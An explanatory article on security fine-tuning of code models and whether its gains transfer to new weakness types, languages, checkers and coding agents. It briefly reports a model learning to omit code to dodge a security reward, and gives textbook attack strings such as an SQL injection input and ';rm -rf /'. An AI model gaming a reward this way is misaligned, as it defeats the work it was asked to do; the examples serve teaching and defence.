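# Does security training of code models carry over to new weakness types, languages and coding agents?

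## Security training and the four kinds of transfer

Security training makes a code-writing language model less likely to produce programs that an attacker can exploit. Developers take a model that can already program and train it further with example answers, preferences or rewards that favour secure code. This training always covers only some kinds of security flaw, in one or a few programming languages, and relies on a particular tool to identify secure code. The gain has transferred if the model also writes safer code than before outside those limits.

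Current models still often write code that works but is insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on short tasks in which a careless solution works but is open to attack. The newest flagship models in the study produced working but insecure code in 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of all attempts. Results are worse on larger tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities to six coding agents, which are models that read and edit files and run commands over many steps. The agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the highest share that was both working and secure was 25%, from Claude Fable 5.

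### Weakness types

Researchers name security flaws by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of software and hardware weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains with outside contributors. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection. In the terms of MITRE's *CWE-89*, the program fails to neutralise special elements in a database command. This Python function has the flaw:

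```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If a visitor types `Ada`, the function returns Ada's record. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition in the query becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, and the function returns the whole table. The fix hands the name to the database separately from the command:

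```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The database now treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up and never as part of the command. Both versions pass a test that looks up the name Ada, so ordinary functional testing misses the flaw.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. SafeCoder, an early method, used security fixes from public code repositories as examples. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) collected 1,327 programming tasks in which a flaw was possible and prompted a strong model to name the weakness types that might apply, draft a solution and revise it. They then fine-tuned other models on the written-out reasoning and the code, leaving out the security prompt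 so that the models would reason this way without being asked.

Preference training works from pairs: one task, with a secure answer and a vulnerable one. A widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a task x with secure answer s and vulnerable answer v, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(s|x) / π₀(s|x) ) − log( π(v|x) / π₀(v|x) ) ] )

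Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the secure answer and halves that of the vulnerable one, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.626. The formula compares the answers only as text, so the loss does not depend on whether either one runs.

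In reinforcement learning with a security reward, the model writes its own attempts and a checker scores them. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and grades each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

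Suppose a model makes four attempts at the user lookup above. One passes the name separately and gets a reward of 1, while the other three paste it into the query and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the secure attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each insecure attempt has −0.58. The update makes the secure attempt more likely and the insecure ones less likely. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This affects transfer because a checker with no rule for a flaw scores secure and insecure attempts alike, so the reward doesn't favour the secure ones.

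The reward also has to keep models from avoiding vulnerabilities simply by writing little or no code. Liu and colleagues saw their model learn to leave out code altogether, so they reserved the full reward for answers that contain secure code and gave refusals 0.8, reasoning that a refusal is still better than a vulnerable program. GRPO can remove this difference because it normalizes rewards within each group of attempts. In a group with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the secure program gets +1.21 and the refusal gets +0.77. But when one attempt is a refusal and the other three are insecure, the refusal gets +1.73, the same as a secure program would have got in its place. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts points from an attempt that is much shorter than the answer the model gave before training,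 and adds points for a similar syntactic structure.

Security training often combines methods. PurpCode's training starts with a supervised stage that teaches security rules and then moves to reinforcement learning, so results for the finished model reflect both stages.

### What decides that code is secure

A static analyser looks for flaw patterns in source code without running it. Liu and colleagues used one, Amazon's CodeGuru, to score Python code during training, and GitHub's CodeQL is common in evaluations. Analysers can process thousands of programs, but a pattern only approximates a flaw. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CodeQL rule against careless checking of web addresses. The rule catches programs that make the check with `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`, but it misses slightly rewritten versions with the same flaw and flags a version that is secure.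 In a set of GitHub Copilot programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

A language-model judge reads the code and classifies it as vulnerable or not. It can handle fragments that do not compile, which many analysers cannot. Wu and colleagues trained a judge with 8 billion parameters to supply their reward. Averaged over four detection benchmarks, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, but only 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. GPT-4.1 did no better on either measure. During training, the judge checks only for the weakness type that the task is meant to provoke, so a program that avoids that weakness but contains a different one can still receive the full security reward.

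An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. For the lookup function, it would submit the string shown earlier and check whether other people's records come back. This is the most direct evidence of the three, since code is judged insecure only when an attack works. However, somebody has to write the test for each task, and a pass means only that those particular attacks failed.

### Two measures that can disagree

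An empty program passes every exploit test, so a security score is of little use without a check that the code works. The correct-and-secure rate is the share of all attempts that produce code that works and is secure. Wang and colleagues call it FuncSec, and Peng and colleagues call it func-sec@1, where the 1 means one attempt per task. The secure share, or SecRatio, is the share of working programs that are also secure.

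Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work, and 30 of those are secure. After security training, only 50 work, and 30 of those are secure. The share of working programs that are secure has risen from 50% to 60%, but the correct-and-secure rate is still 30%. Whether the training helped depends on how the model is used. Someone who deploys every program that passes the functional tests now ships 20 insecure programs instead of 30, but someone who needs a program that both works and is secure has the same chance of getting one as before.

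The two measures also diverge in real results. When Peng and colleagues retested a CodeLlama model after SafeCoder training, its secure share rose from 45% to 48%, but its correct-and-secure rate fell from 13.8% to 7.4% because it produced only half as much working code. Reporting the secure share alone would have made this look like progress. The correct-and-secure rate is therefore the safer main measure, although it can rise simply because a model has become better at programming.

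### CWEval and BaxBench

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from two benchmarks that use exploit tests. CWEval, by Peng and colleagues, has 119 short tasks covering 31 weakness types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model receives a function signature and a description of what the function should do, with no mention of security, and writes the body. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another checks for a specific security flaw. For example, the security tests use a time limit to detect denial of service and a memory-error detector to catch out-of-bounds access in C. Each task also has a secure reference solution and an insecure one that passes the functional tests, which shows that the flaw is avoidable and that working code can still have it. Peng and colleagues avoided third-party libraries where possible and translated tasks between languages, so a core set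 of problems appears in all five. Another 11 tasks cover memory errors in C. Each answer is a single function, so CWEval doesn't measure how a model handles larger programs.

Each task in *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to write a complete backend, the server side of a web application. The benchmark combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks in six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. Each application is first tested for functionality, then attacked while running with exploits by security experts that cover 13 weakness types. Wang and colleagues found the tasks so hard that their open models, of 14 to 70 billion parameters, produced too few working backends for meaningful security results. They therefore trained the models on the benchmark's output format first and measured the effect of security training from there, so that familiarity with the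 format would not be mistaken for a security gain.

Many BaxBench experiments also use only part of the benchmark, so the counts are small. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run on the 28 scenarios in one framework, with security requirements added to each prompt and no training. The secure share rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of applications that were both correct and secure only rose from 17 to 18. BaxBench applications start from an empty project, so neither benchmark tests changes to existing code.

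### The four kinds of transfer

Liu and colleagues quote a figure of 943 weakness types on MITRE's list in 2025, and MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) gives 956. The training list, the set of types covered by the training data and reward, is far shorter in every published method discussed here: 24 types for the reinforcement learning of Wu and colleagues, 78 for SecPI and 90 for PurpCode. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because MITRE also counts hardware weaknesses that no web application could have. Even so, the training lists leave out hundreds of software weaknesses, and writing training data and a reliable checker for each one in each language is impractical. The value of security training therefore depends on four kinds of transfer.

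Transfer to held-out types means that a model avoids types of flaw that researchers excluded from its security training. In log injection (CWE-117), for example, an attacker forges a log entry by slipping a line break into a log message. As with SQL injection, the program can prevent this by neutralising special characters in outside text. A model that had learned this general principle from database queries should apply it to logs. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that almost every model they tested, whatever its training, still writes the text into the log unchanged.

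Transfer to other languages is uncertain because secure code often depends on what a language's libraries do by default. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at programs that verify the signature on a token, a piece of data a server uses to recognise a user. Among working solutions, 4% were insecure in Python and 73% in Go. The Python library refuses to decode a token unless the programmer names the signing algorithm, so the model gets this right almost automatically. Liu and colleagues trained their model for secure coding in Python, where it has little occasion to learn why naming the algorithm matters.

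Transfer to other checkers means that the gain still appears when a different tool checks the code. A model trained with rewards from CodeGuru may have learned to write secure programs, or only to avoid the patterns that CodeGuru flags. An exploit test could distinguish these two cases, which would produce the same CodeGuru results.

Transfer to repositories and coding agents means that a gain on single functions also holds in a multi-file project. In such a project, a flaw may depend on code in another file, and an agent takes many steps before it writes the risky line.

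Experiments often change several of these conditions at once. When Wang and colleagues tested PurpCode on CWEval, the checker was new to the model, and its secure-coding training had not covered four of the five languages. A weak overall score in such a test is not enough to identify which change caused it.

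## Three views of what the training teaches

Researchers disagree about what a code model learns from security training. On what can be called the habit view, training brings out a general practice of looking for flaws, which should help with any flaw the model already knows about. On the pattern view, the model learns to avoid the particular patterns in its training data and to satisfy a particular checker. The similarity view, which lies between them, is that training helps with other flaws to the extent that they resemble the ones in the training data. If the habit view is right, training on a few kinds of flaw may be enough, but if the pattern view is right, training has to cover every new kind.

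### The habit view

The case for a general habit begins with evidence that models already know how to avoid security flaws but don't use that knowledge by default. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce vulnerable code about as often as other models. But Wang and colleagues, citing the BaxBench results, point out in the SecPI paper that reasoning models can avoid flaws effectively when told to.

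They illustrate this with the task of writing a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page. A careless solution is `return "Welcome " + name`. If a visitor registers under a name that contains a script, the browser of anyone who views the message will run it. This flaw is called cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The fix is to escape the name, so that the browser displays it as text. The reasoning model QwQ 32B wrote the careless version. When the prompt told it to write secure code, its reasoning addressed security, but its code only stripped whitespace from the name, which doesn't help. After SecPI training and with no security prompt, the model went through the weakness types that might apply, identified cross-site scripting and escaped the name.

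Wang and colleagues conclude that a vague reminder is too weak and that the model needs the step-by-step procedure SecPI teaches. The procedure doesn't refer to any particular flaw, so a model that has learned to follow it by default should also do so on tasks involving flaws that were absent from its training.

One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons supports this reading. An untrained model wrote the most secure code when the prompt named the exact weakness types to avoid. But training on a teacher model's reasoning gave much worse results when the teacher's prompt named those types than when the teacher had to find them itself. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher skipping the search when it is given the types, so the student never learns to search. If the training worked mainly by supplying facts about flaws, naming the correct types should have done no harm. However, the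 comparison covered CWEval as a whole, so it is better evidence of how the gain arises than of how far it carries over.

Reinforcement learning offers another argument that secure coding knowledge is latent before training. In SecCoderX, the method of Wu and colleagues, the model gets no secure program to copy. Training can only reinforce attempts the model makes itself, so the model must already be able to write the secure version at least some of the time. The reward makes it use that knowledge more often. This argument is strong for the 24 weakness types on SecCoderX's training list, but it doesn't show that practice on those types also brings out latent knowledge of other types.

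In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasize where in a program the training signal applies. Their method, Tree-like Self-Play, is a form of preference training. A language model marks the "risk nodes" in a secure program, the places where a wrong choice would create a vulnerability. In C, one such place is just before the name of a function that copies text, where the model could choose `strncpy`, which takes a maximum length, or `strcpy`, which copies everything and can write past the end of the destination. At each risk node, an earlier version of the model writes a continuation, and the current version learns to prefer the original secure code over it.

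The loss has the same form as the DPO loss above, with the earlier version of the model as the frozen copy. The secure program s and the model's own version v are identical up to the risk node, so the probability of the shared code cancels out:

log π(s|x) − log π(v|x) = log π(rest of s | x, shared code) − log π(rest of v | x, shared code)

Only the code after the fork affects the loss. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains on every token of the program, and Chen and colleagues think this leads models to memorise specific fixes. They think training at the forks teaches "abstract, language-agnostic security logic", so they expect a model trained on C and C++ to write safer Python.

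This argument has a weakness, because the published algorithm treats every continuation by the earlier model as the inferior one without checking that it is vulnerable. If the earlier model also chooses `strncpy`, training on the pair teaches the current model to write like the original developer, which has little to do with security. Such pairs should become more common as the model improves, and Chen and colleagues note that the negative examples become less challenging over time.

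A coding agent's habit of looking for flaws should be visible in what it does before it submits its work. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks that both had solved. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for security risks that the task description left unstated. The two models also differ in general ability, so this comparison alone proves little. But among GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions, the secure ones also came more often with planning aimed at the relevant flaw. The paper also reports that training an agent only on secure solutions mostly taught it to imitate how the feature was built, so SecureVibe adds separate exercises in identifying security requirements and writing security tests.

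### The pattern view

The opposing case starts from the many weakness types that training lists leave out. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *SecCoder*, a different method from SecCoderX, argue that these omissions make code especially prone to "mismatched generalization". The term comes from research on safety training and describes training that fails to reach a domain in which the model is nevertheless capable. Their example is SVEN, an early method that steers a model with learned vectors placed before the prompt. They report that SVEN's gain is smaller on unseen cases.

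SecCoder therefore leaves the model unchanged. It finds the secure program most similar to the task in a library and adds it to the prompt. When someone discovers a new vulnerability, the maintainers add a corrected program to the library, so the method doesn't depend on what the model learned about old flaws carrying over to new ones.

The training objective gives a more specific reason for doubt. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, introduced SafeCoder, the supervised method mentioned earlier. One of their examples is a function that generates an encryption key. The vulnerable version calls `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`, which makes a key that is too short, and the fix changes 1024 to 2048. SafeCoder compares the two programs and applies its loss only to the tokens that differ:

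loss = − Σ mₜ · log P(sₜ) − Σ mₜ · log(1 − P(vₜ))

The first sum runs over the tokens of the secure program and the second over those of the vulnerable one. The mask m is 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the rest, and each probability is conditioned on the instruction and the preceding code. Suppose 2048 and 1024 are each a single token, and the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.3 and 1024 a probability of 0.6. The loss is 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the loss drops to 0.16.

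A model can achieve that entire reduction by learning that 2048 comes after `bits=`, without learning why short keys are weak or anything about other weaknesses, such as predictable random numbers. Most examples in SafeCoder's data involve more complicated changes, but the differing tokens still make up only about 9% of each program on average. SafeCoder deliberately restricts the loss to these tokens to give the model a strong signal about security. According to the pattern view, such a signal can be strong but still very narrow.

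He and colleagues also seem not to have counted on much transfer when they assembled their data. They write that an effective dataset needs comprehensive coverage of vulnerability types and programming languages. During training they treat each combination of a weakness type and a language as a separate class, and duplicate examples from small classes until each has at least 20 or 40, depending on the experiment. They say they do this because a model may do poorly on classes with little data. They would have less reason to worry if a model could learn to avoid SQL injection in JavaScript from fixes for it in Python.

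Reinforcement learning replaces the example fix with a score, but the same objection applies to the score. For example, in the SecCoderX reward outlined earlier, the judge's verdict on the intended weakness is worth 2 points or 0. An attempt gets another point if it is no more than 30% shorter or 50% longer than the answer from before training. An attempt that is 30% to 50% shorter loses half a point, and one that is more than 50% shorter or longer loses 2 points. Similarity of structure also adds to the score.

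Take a vulnerable answer of 20 lines, and assume that the total is the plain sum of these parts and that the similarity score runs from 0 to 1. The similarity scores for the two secure versions here are invented for illustration:

| Attempt | Security | Length | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vulnerable program, 20 lines | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same program with a three-line check that removes the flaw | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
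| Secure redesign, 35 lines | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The redesign scores lower than the program that still has the flaw. Wu and colleagues lack functional tests for their 24,000 training tasks, so they reward closeness to the earlier answer as a stand-in for working code. They also observe that most security fixes add code, such as a condition or an error handler. Even so, the model gets the highest reward for adding a small check of the kind the judge looks for, and no reward for considering any other weakness.

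In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether models trained or prompted for security have learned to reason about it or have overfitted to known vulnerability patterns. They test this by changing the text around a task but not the task or its tests. One change turns an instruction in a comment into a beginner's question, and another deletes every comment but one. A model that works out the risks from the task itself should cope with both. A third change reverses security advice, for instance from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Failure there is harder to interpret, since a model could understand the risk and still follow the comment.

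Tessa and colleagues examined SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, which improves security by rewriting the prompt. None of these methods trains the code model with a security reward, so the researchers' doubts apply to reinforcement learning only through the argument about what the reward covers.

### From SafeCoder to SecPI

The two views are not held by separate groups of researchers. Jingxuan He, Mark Vero and Martin Vechev co-wrote both SafeCoder, which has four authors, and SecPI, which has six. SecPI cites SafeCoder when it states that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier method of this kind had shown strong generalisation across weakness types. It then reports such generalisation for its own method.

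They attribute the change to both the data and the models. Earlier datasets were mined from code repositories, built by hand or annotated by experts, which limited the range of flaws they covered. These datasets also contained finished code without reasoning, so a model could learn that a fix was right but not how a programmer would arrive at it. Reasoning models had since appeared that could work through possible flaws before writing anything. The training target also changed, from the few tokens of a fix to a whole written analysis.

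On this account, the pattern view may be correct about older methods and the habit view about newer ones. But the type of model, the range of the data and the training target all changed together, so it is hard to say which of them matters. The range of the data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues also report gains on memory-safety flaws after training only on injection flaws. The role of reasoning is less certain, because they leave models without built-in reasoning to future work.

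### The similarity view

Some researchers find gains outside the covered types but think the gains depend on what the flaws have in common. Shi and Zhang (2025) take this position in *RESCUE*, based on a system that involves no training. RESCUE adds security guidelines and short secure examples to the prompt. To build its knowledge base, they grouped 704 vulnerability fixes from SafeCoder's training data by weakness type and had a language model summarise each group. One resulting guideline is to replace `yaml.load()` with `yaml.safe_load()`, because `yaml.load()` can execute code hidden in a configuration file.

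RESCUE also helped with weakness types missing from its knowledge base, though less on average than with the types it covered. Shi and Zhang suggest that this is because weakness types often share a structure, as the many variants of buffer overflow do, and because much security advice applies to more than one type. They also think that security text in the prompt can activate relevant knowledge from the model's original training. This last explanation is close to the habit view, and it doesn't require the flaws to resemble each other. RESCUE therefore supports the similarity view only in part. It is also indirect evidence about the effects of training, because its security knowledge is in the prompt.

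Shi and Zhang also distinguish between flaws that break a local rule and flaws that depend on a particular library. A program that copies data into a buffer has to check the size first, whatever else it does. But a model can't learn that `yaml.load()` can run code from what it learns about buffers. RESCUE's average gain was somewhat larger for flaws that break local rules, which Shi and Zhang attribute to those rules being easier to extract from past fixes and to apply. If the same is true of training, lessons about a specific library should carry over poorly.

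Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, studied model editing, a more direct intervention that changes a small part of a model's parameters so that a given input leads to a chosen output. Each edit used up to 150 tokens of code leading up to a flaw, followed by the first 50 tokens of the fix. Most of the editing methods kept part of their gain on new weakness types, although such narrow material seems likely to produce pure memorisation. Sun and colleagues conclude that more than memorisation is involved.

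Sun and colleagues suspect that how well an edit transfers depends on how the method stores it. UltraEdit calculates a parameter change in a single step and may tie the secure behaviour to contexts like the edited ones, so that flaws with a different structure benefit less. DINM finds the neurons most relevant to the domain and adjusts those, which may capture something broader about security. Security scores can't confirm these explanations, because they measure how well a method transfers and not what the changed parameters represent.

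Proponents of the habit view have reported results that also fit the similarity view. Chen and colleagues found that Tree-like Self-Play worked best where the risky choice and its consequence are close together, as in cross-site scripting. It did worse on flaws such as use after free, where one line releases memory and a distant line still uses it. A general habit of asking what could go wrong should help with both kinds of flaw, unless the model is less able to spot the second.

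The SecureVibe team, Wang and colleagues, give a more specific example. One version of their agent, which learned from detailed security hints, did comparatively well at preventing dangerous file uploads (CWE-434), a weakness type absent from the training data. They attribute this to the similarity between dangerous uploads and path traversal (CWE-22), in which an attacker uses `../` in a file name to get out of the permitted folder. However, the hints on path traversal also dealt with file names and extensions, and checking the extension is a common defence against dangerous uploads, so the training material already contained part of what the agent needed for the new type.

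One problem with this view is that researchers have no agreed definition of similarity. Shi and Zhang class null pointer errors, in which a program uses an address that points to nothing, as flaws with explicit local rules. Chen and colleagues list one form of the same error, CWE-690, among those their method handles badly, because the program may fail to check a value long before it uses it. Both groups base their reasoning on how local a flaw is, but they reach opposite conclusions about closely related flaws. Unless researchers decide how to measure similarity before they run a test, they can explain any result afterward by calling the flaws similar if the training carried over and different if it didn't.

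### What each view predicts

Few of these researchers have made predictions for all four kinds of transfer, so the predictions below follow from their arguments. Many experimental results would fit more than one view. If training on SQL injection also reduces command injection, both the habit view and the similarity view can explain it, since both flaws involve outside text ending up inside a command. A reduction in flaws with a very different cause, such as memory errors, would support the habit view.

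When training fails to transfer to a flaw, the model may never have known about that flaw, and the habit view predicts gains only where the model already has the knowledge. Researchers can check this by prompting the untrained model to avoid that specific flaw. If it succeeds, but the trained model still makes the mistake without that instruction, the knowledge was available and the habit did not extend to that flaw.

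Results with a new checker mainly test the pattern view. Repository tasks test all three views, because the agent has to notice a risk whose cause may be in a file it hasn't opened.

| What changes | Habit view | Pattern view | Similarity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out weakness types | Gains on any type the model can avoid when prompted, however different from those in training | Little or no gain outside the training list | Gains on types with a similar cause or fix, and smaller gains as the resemblance weakens |
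| Programming language | Gains in every language the model knows well | Gains only where the risky code looks much the same | Gains where the fix works the same way in both languages, but not where it depends on a library |
| Checker | Most of the gain remains, including under exploit tests | Much of the gain disappears | The gain remains for flaws that both checkers cover and fades for unfamiliar variants |
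| Repositories and coding agents | Gains, provided that the agent keeps looking for risks over many steps | Little gain, because small local edits rarely fix flaws that span several files | Gains on flaws contained in one function, and little on flaws that depend on other files |

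## What counts as an unseen weakness type

The three views differ most on flaws that security training left out, so an experiment can distinguish between the views only if those flaws are really different from the ones in training. Researchers usually choose the left-out flaws by CWE number, which is convenient. But two CWE numbers can stand for almost the same mistake, and a model that has learned to avoid one may have nothing new to learn about the other.

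### The CWE hierarchy

MITRE's *Complete Weakness Hierarchy* arranges every weakness in a tree, mainly by the behaviour at fault. At the top are pillars, which are broad themes. Below them come classes, which are still abstract and rarely tied to one language, then bases, which are specific enough for MITRE to give methods of detection and prevention. Variants, at the bottom, usually belong to a particular language or technology. Two small parts of the tree look like this:

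```
CWE-74  Special elements in output to another component (class)
└─ CWE-77  Command injection (class)
   ├─ CWE-78  Operating system command injection (base)
   └─ CWE-88  Argument injection (base)

CWE-118  Access outside a resource's range (class)
└─ CWE-119  Access outside a memory buffer (class)
   ├─ CWE-125  Out-of-bounds read (base)
   └─ CWE-787  Out-of-bounds write (base)
      └─ CWE-121  Stack-based buffer overflow (variant)
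```

Each entry is a special case of the one above it, so a training list that includes CWE-119 already covers CWE-787, even if that number appears nowhere in the data. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE 1000 Overview* shows that the tree is also uneven, with four levels under one pillar and up to six under others, so moving up one level doesn't always lose the same amount of detail.

### New numbers for old flaws

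MITRE's *CWE-77* covers programs that build a command from outside text without neutralising characters that could change its meaning. MITRE's *CWE-78* narrows this to operating system commands. For example, a program might run `ls` on a folder name supplied by a visitor. If the visitor enters `;rm -rf /`, the semicolon ends the `ls` command and `rm` then deletes files. This program fits both definitions, and MITRE uses the same C program as an example in both entries. Dataset labels may not separate the two, since an earlier edition of *CWE-77* includes a note that people often choose it when they mean CWE-78. A researcher who trains a model on one and tests it on the other may therefore be testing a weakness the model saw in training.

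Out-of-bounds writes and reads are closely related weakness types. MITRE's *CWE-787* describes writing data "past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer", and *CWE-125* describes reading data from those locations. Checking that a position lies inside the buffer prevents both.

Path traversal and dangerous file uploads have different parents in the tree. MITRE's *CWE-22* is under CWE-706, which covers names that resolve to the wrong thing, while MITRE's *CWE-434* is under CWE-669, which covers improper transfers between areas of control. Yet the two flaws often occur in the same few lines. MITRE illustrates both with one Java upload program that accepts any type of file and lets `../` in the file name change where the file is saved. The program would have neither flaw if it generated its own file name and extension instead of using the visitor's. This overlap is another reason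 to be cautious about SecureVibe's good results on uploads.

The tree can also make two flaws look more alike than they are. CWE-78 and CWE-88 are both children of CWE-77, but they can need different fixes. If a program passes a folder name to `ls` as a separate argument, without a shell, `ls` treats `;rm -rf /` as just a name. But it still treats `-aR` as an option and lists all the subfolders, which is argument injection. Even a single CWE number can cover different mistakes. Under CWE-78, MITRE distinguishes failing to clean an argument from letting an outsider choose the entire command, and calls these "distinct programmer errors".

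Researchers can still use distance in the tree as a measure of similarity that they fix before an experiment. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (Adnan, Srun and Kuhn, 2026) uses such a distance to train models that identify flaws, with a smaller penalty for a wrong answer close to the true type. But if researchers used this distance to choose held-out types, it would put path traversal and file uploads too far apart. CWE 5.0, announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), records "dimensions" of a weakness, such as "read" and "memory buffer" for CWE-125, so researchers could instead count how many dimensions two types share. It also adds an "Overlaps" relationship for types that cover some of the same weaknesses.

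### Three ways to split the list

The easiest split is by exact number, so that any weakness type whose number is missing from the training list counts as unseen. Success on these types shows that the gain extends beyond the labels in the training data, but the model may have seen similar mistakes under other numbers. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) uses "unseen" in this sense for a system that adds past vulnerability fixes to the prompt and involves no training. On 13 types for which the system had no directly linked fixes, 85.2% of its programs were correct and secure. But it is designed to use fixes from related types when it has none for the type in question, so it could still draw on closely related examples.

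A family split holds out a class and everything below it. For example, researchers might remove all of CWE-77 but keep SQL injection and cross-site scripting in training. Success would show that the model can keep outside text from acting as instructions in a new setting, as both the habit view and the similarity view predict. Researchers can take families from the tree or from another MITRE view that places every weakness in exactly one group. Either choice will separate some closely related weaknesses because, as MITRE acknowledges, weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic".

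In a far split, the held-out flaws have a different cause and a different usual fix from the training flaws. For example, SecPI trains a model on injection flaws and tests it on memory-safety flaws. Success on this test favours the habit view, unless the two kinds of flaw have something in common. They may, because MITRE gives the same advice to "assume all input is malicious" for command injection and for out-of-bounds reads. Training on injection could teach a model to check its input, which would also prevent some memory errors. A stricter test would include flaws that need no malicious input, such as the short encryption key in SafeCoder's data. Researchers should also list the CWE numbers on each side of the split, since MITRE's *CWE-119* describes "memory safety" as an informal term whose scope practitioners probably disagree about.

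The choice of split can reverse the conclusion about a single model. Suppose its security training consists entirely of out-of-bounds reads in C, and it learns to check the index first:

```c
int get(int *a, int len, int i, int *out) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= len) return -1;
    *out = a[i];
    return 0;
}
```

The exact-number test holds out CWE-787 and asks for a function that stores a value. The same check makes it secure:

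```c
int set(int *a, int len, int i, int value) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= len) return -1;
    a[i] = value;
    return 0;
}
```

The far test asks for a program that lists a folder chosen by the user. The model writes:

```c
char cmd[256] = {0};
snprintf(cmd, sizeof(cmd), "ls %s", dirname);
system(cmd);
```

`snprintf` stops writing at the end of the buffer, so this code causes no memory error, but `;rm -rf /` still runs as a command. In an example from Gadey and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B wrote essentially these lines in response to a prompt that didn't mention security. If training raised the model's score from 8 to 17 out of 20 on storing values but left it at 8 on listing folders, researchers could truthfully report a gain on an unseen weakness type, even though the model had learned only one check.

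### Earlier exposure and mixed tasks

Even in a far split, "unseen" can only mean unseen in security training, because the base model has already encountered the flaws in pretraining. MITRE's list has been public for 20 years, and pretraining data contain both vulnerable code and explanations of what is wrong with it. Adnan and colleagues, for example, tested their flaw-identifying models on path traversal, operating system command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Their security training data barely covered these four types, but they note that the types were probably common in the base model's pretraining data.

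The habit view relies on this earlier exposure, so a gain on a famous flaw such as SQL injection may not extend to one the model has rarely seen. A new benchmark can still test familiar flaws. For SecPI, Wang and colleagues used models whose knowledge cutoffs came before the release of CWEval and BaxBench, so the models couldn't have memorised the tasks, but they had already seen the flaws. A new CWE number can also cover a familiar kind of flaw. CWE-1427, for example, covers outside text that changes the meaning of a language model's prompt, and MITRE lists it as a child of CWE-77, command injection.

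Held-out flaws can also enter security training through tasks written for other flaws. The C program that MITRE uses for both CWE-77 and CWE-78 copies a file name into a fixed-size buffer and then runs the result as a command. MITRE notes that a very long name might also overflow the buffer. If researchers train on injection and hold out memory safety, this program would go into training as an injection example. If its secure version opens the file directly instead of building a command, it no longer needs the buffer, so the fix also removes the possible overflow. To avoid this, researchers would have to label each training example with every flaw it contains and remove any that contain a held-out type.

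Training on written reasoning can also expose a model to a held-out weakness type. An illustration in the SecPI paper shows an analysis that mentions CWE-130, the mishandling of inconsistent length values, and describes it as probably not applicable. If CWE-130 were held out, a model trained on that analysis would still have practised checking for it. Researchers therefore need to search the reasoning text as well as the code for held-out types.

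### Small test sets

Suppose a trained model succeeds on 15 of 20 held-out tasks, or 75%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the underlying success rate, where p is the observed rate, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96:

interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.750 + 0.096 ± 0.213) / 1.192

= 0.53 to 0.89

The model might succeed on barely half of such tasks or on almost nine in ten.

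Testing the model on the same tasks before and after training makes the comparison more precise, but 20 tasks are still few. Suppose the model solved 11 before training and 15 after. The evidence for a real improvement is strongest if training added four successes and lost none. Even then, if training had no real effect, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold. Wang and colleagues take five samples per task on the security benchmarks, which reduces the effect of luck in any single attempt but doesn't add new tasks.

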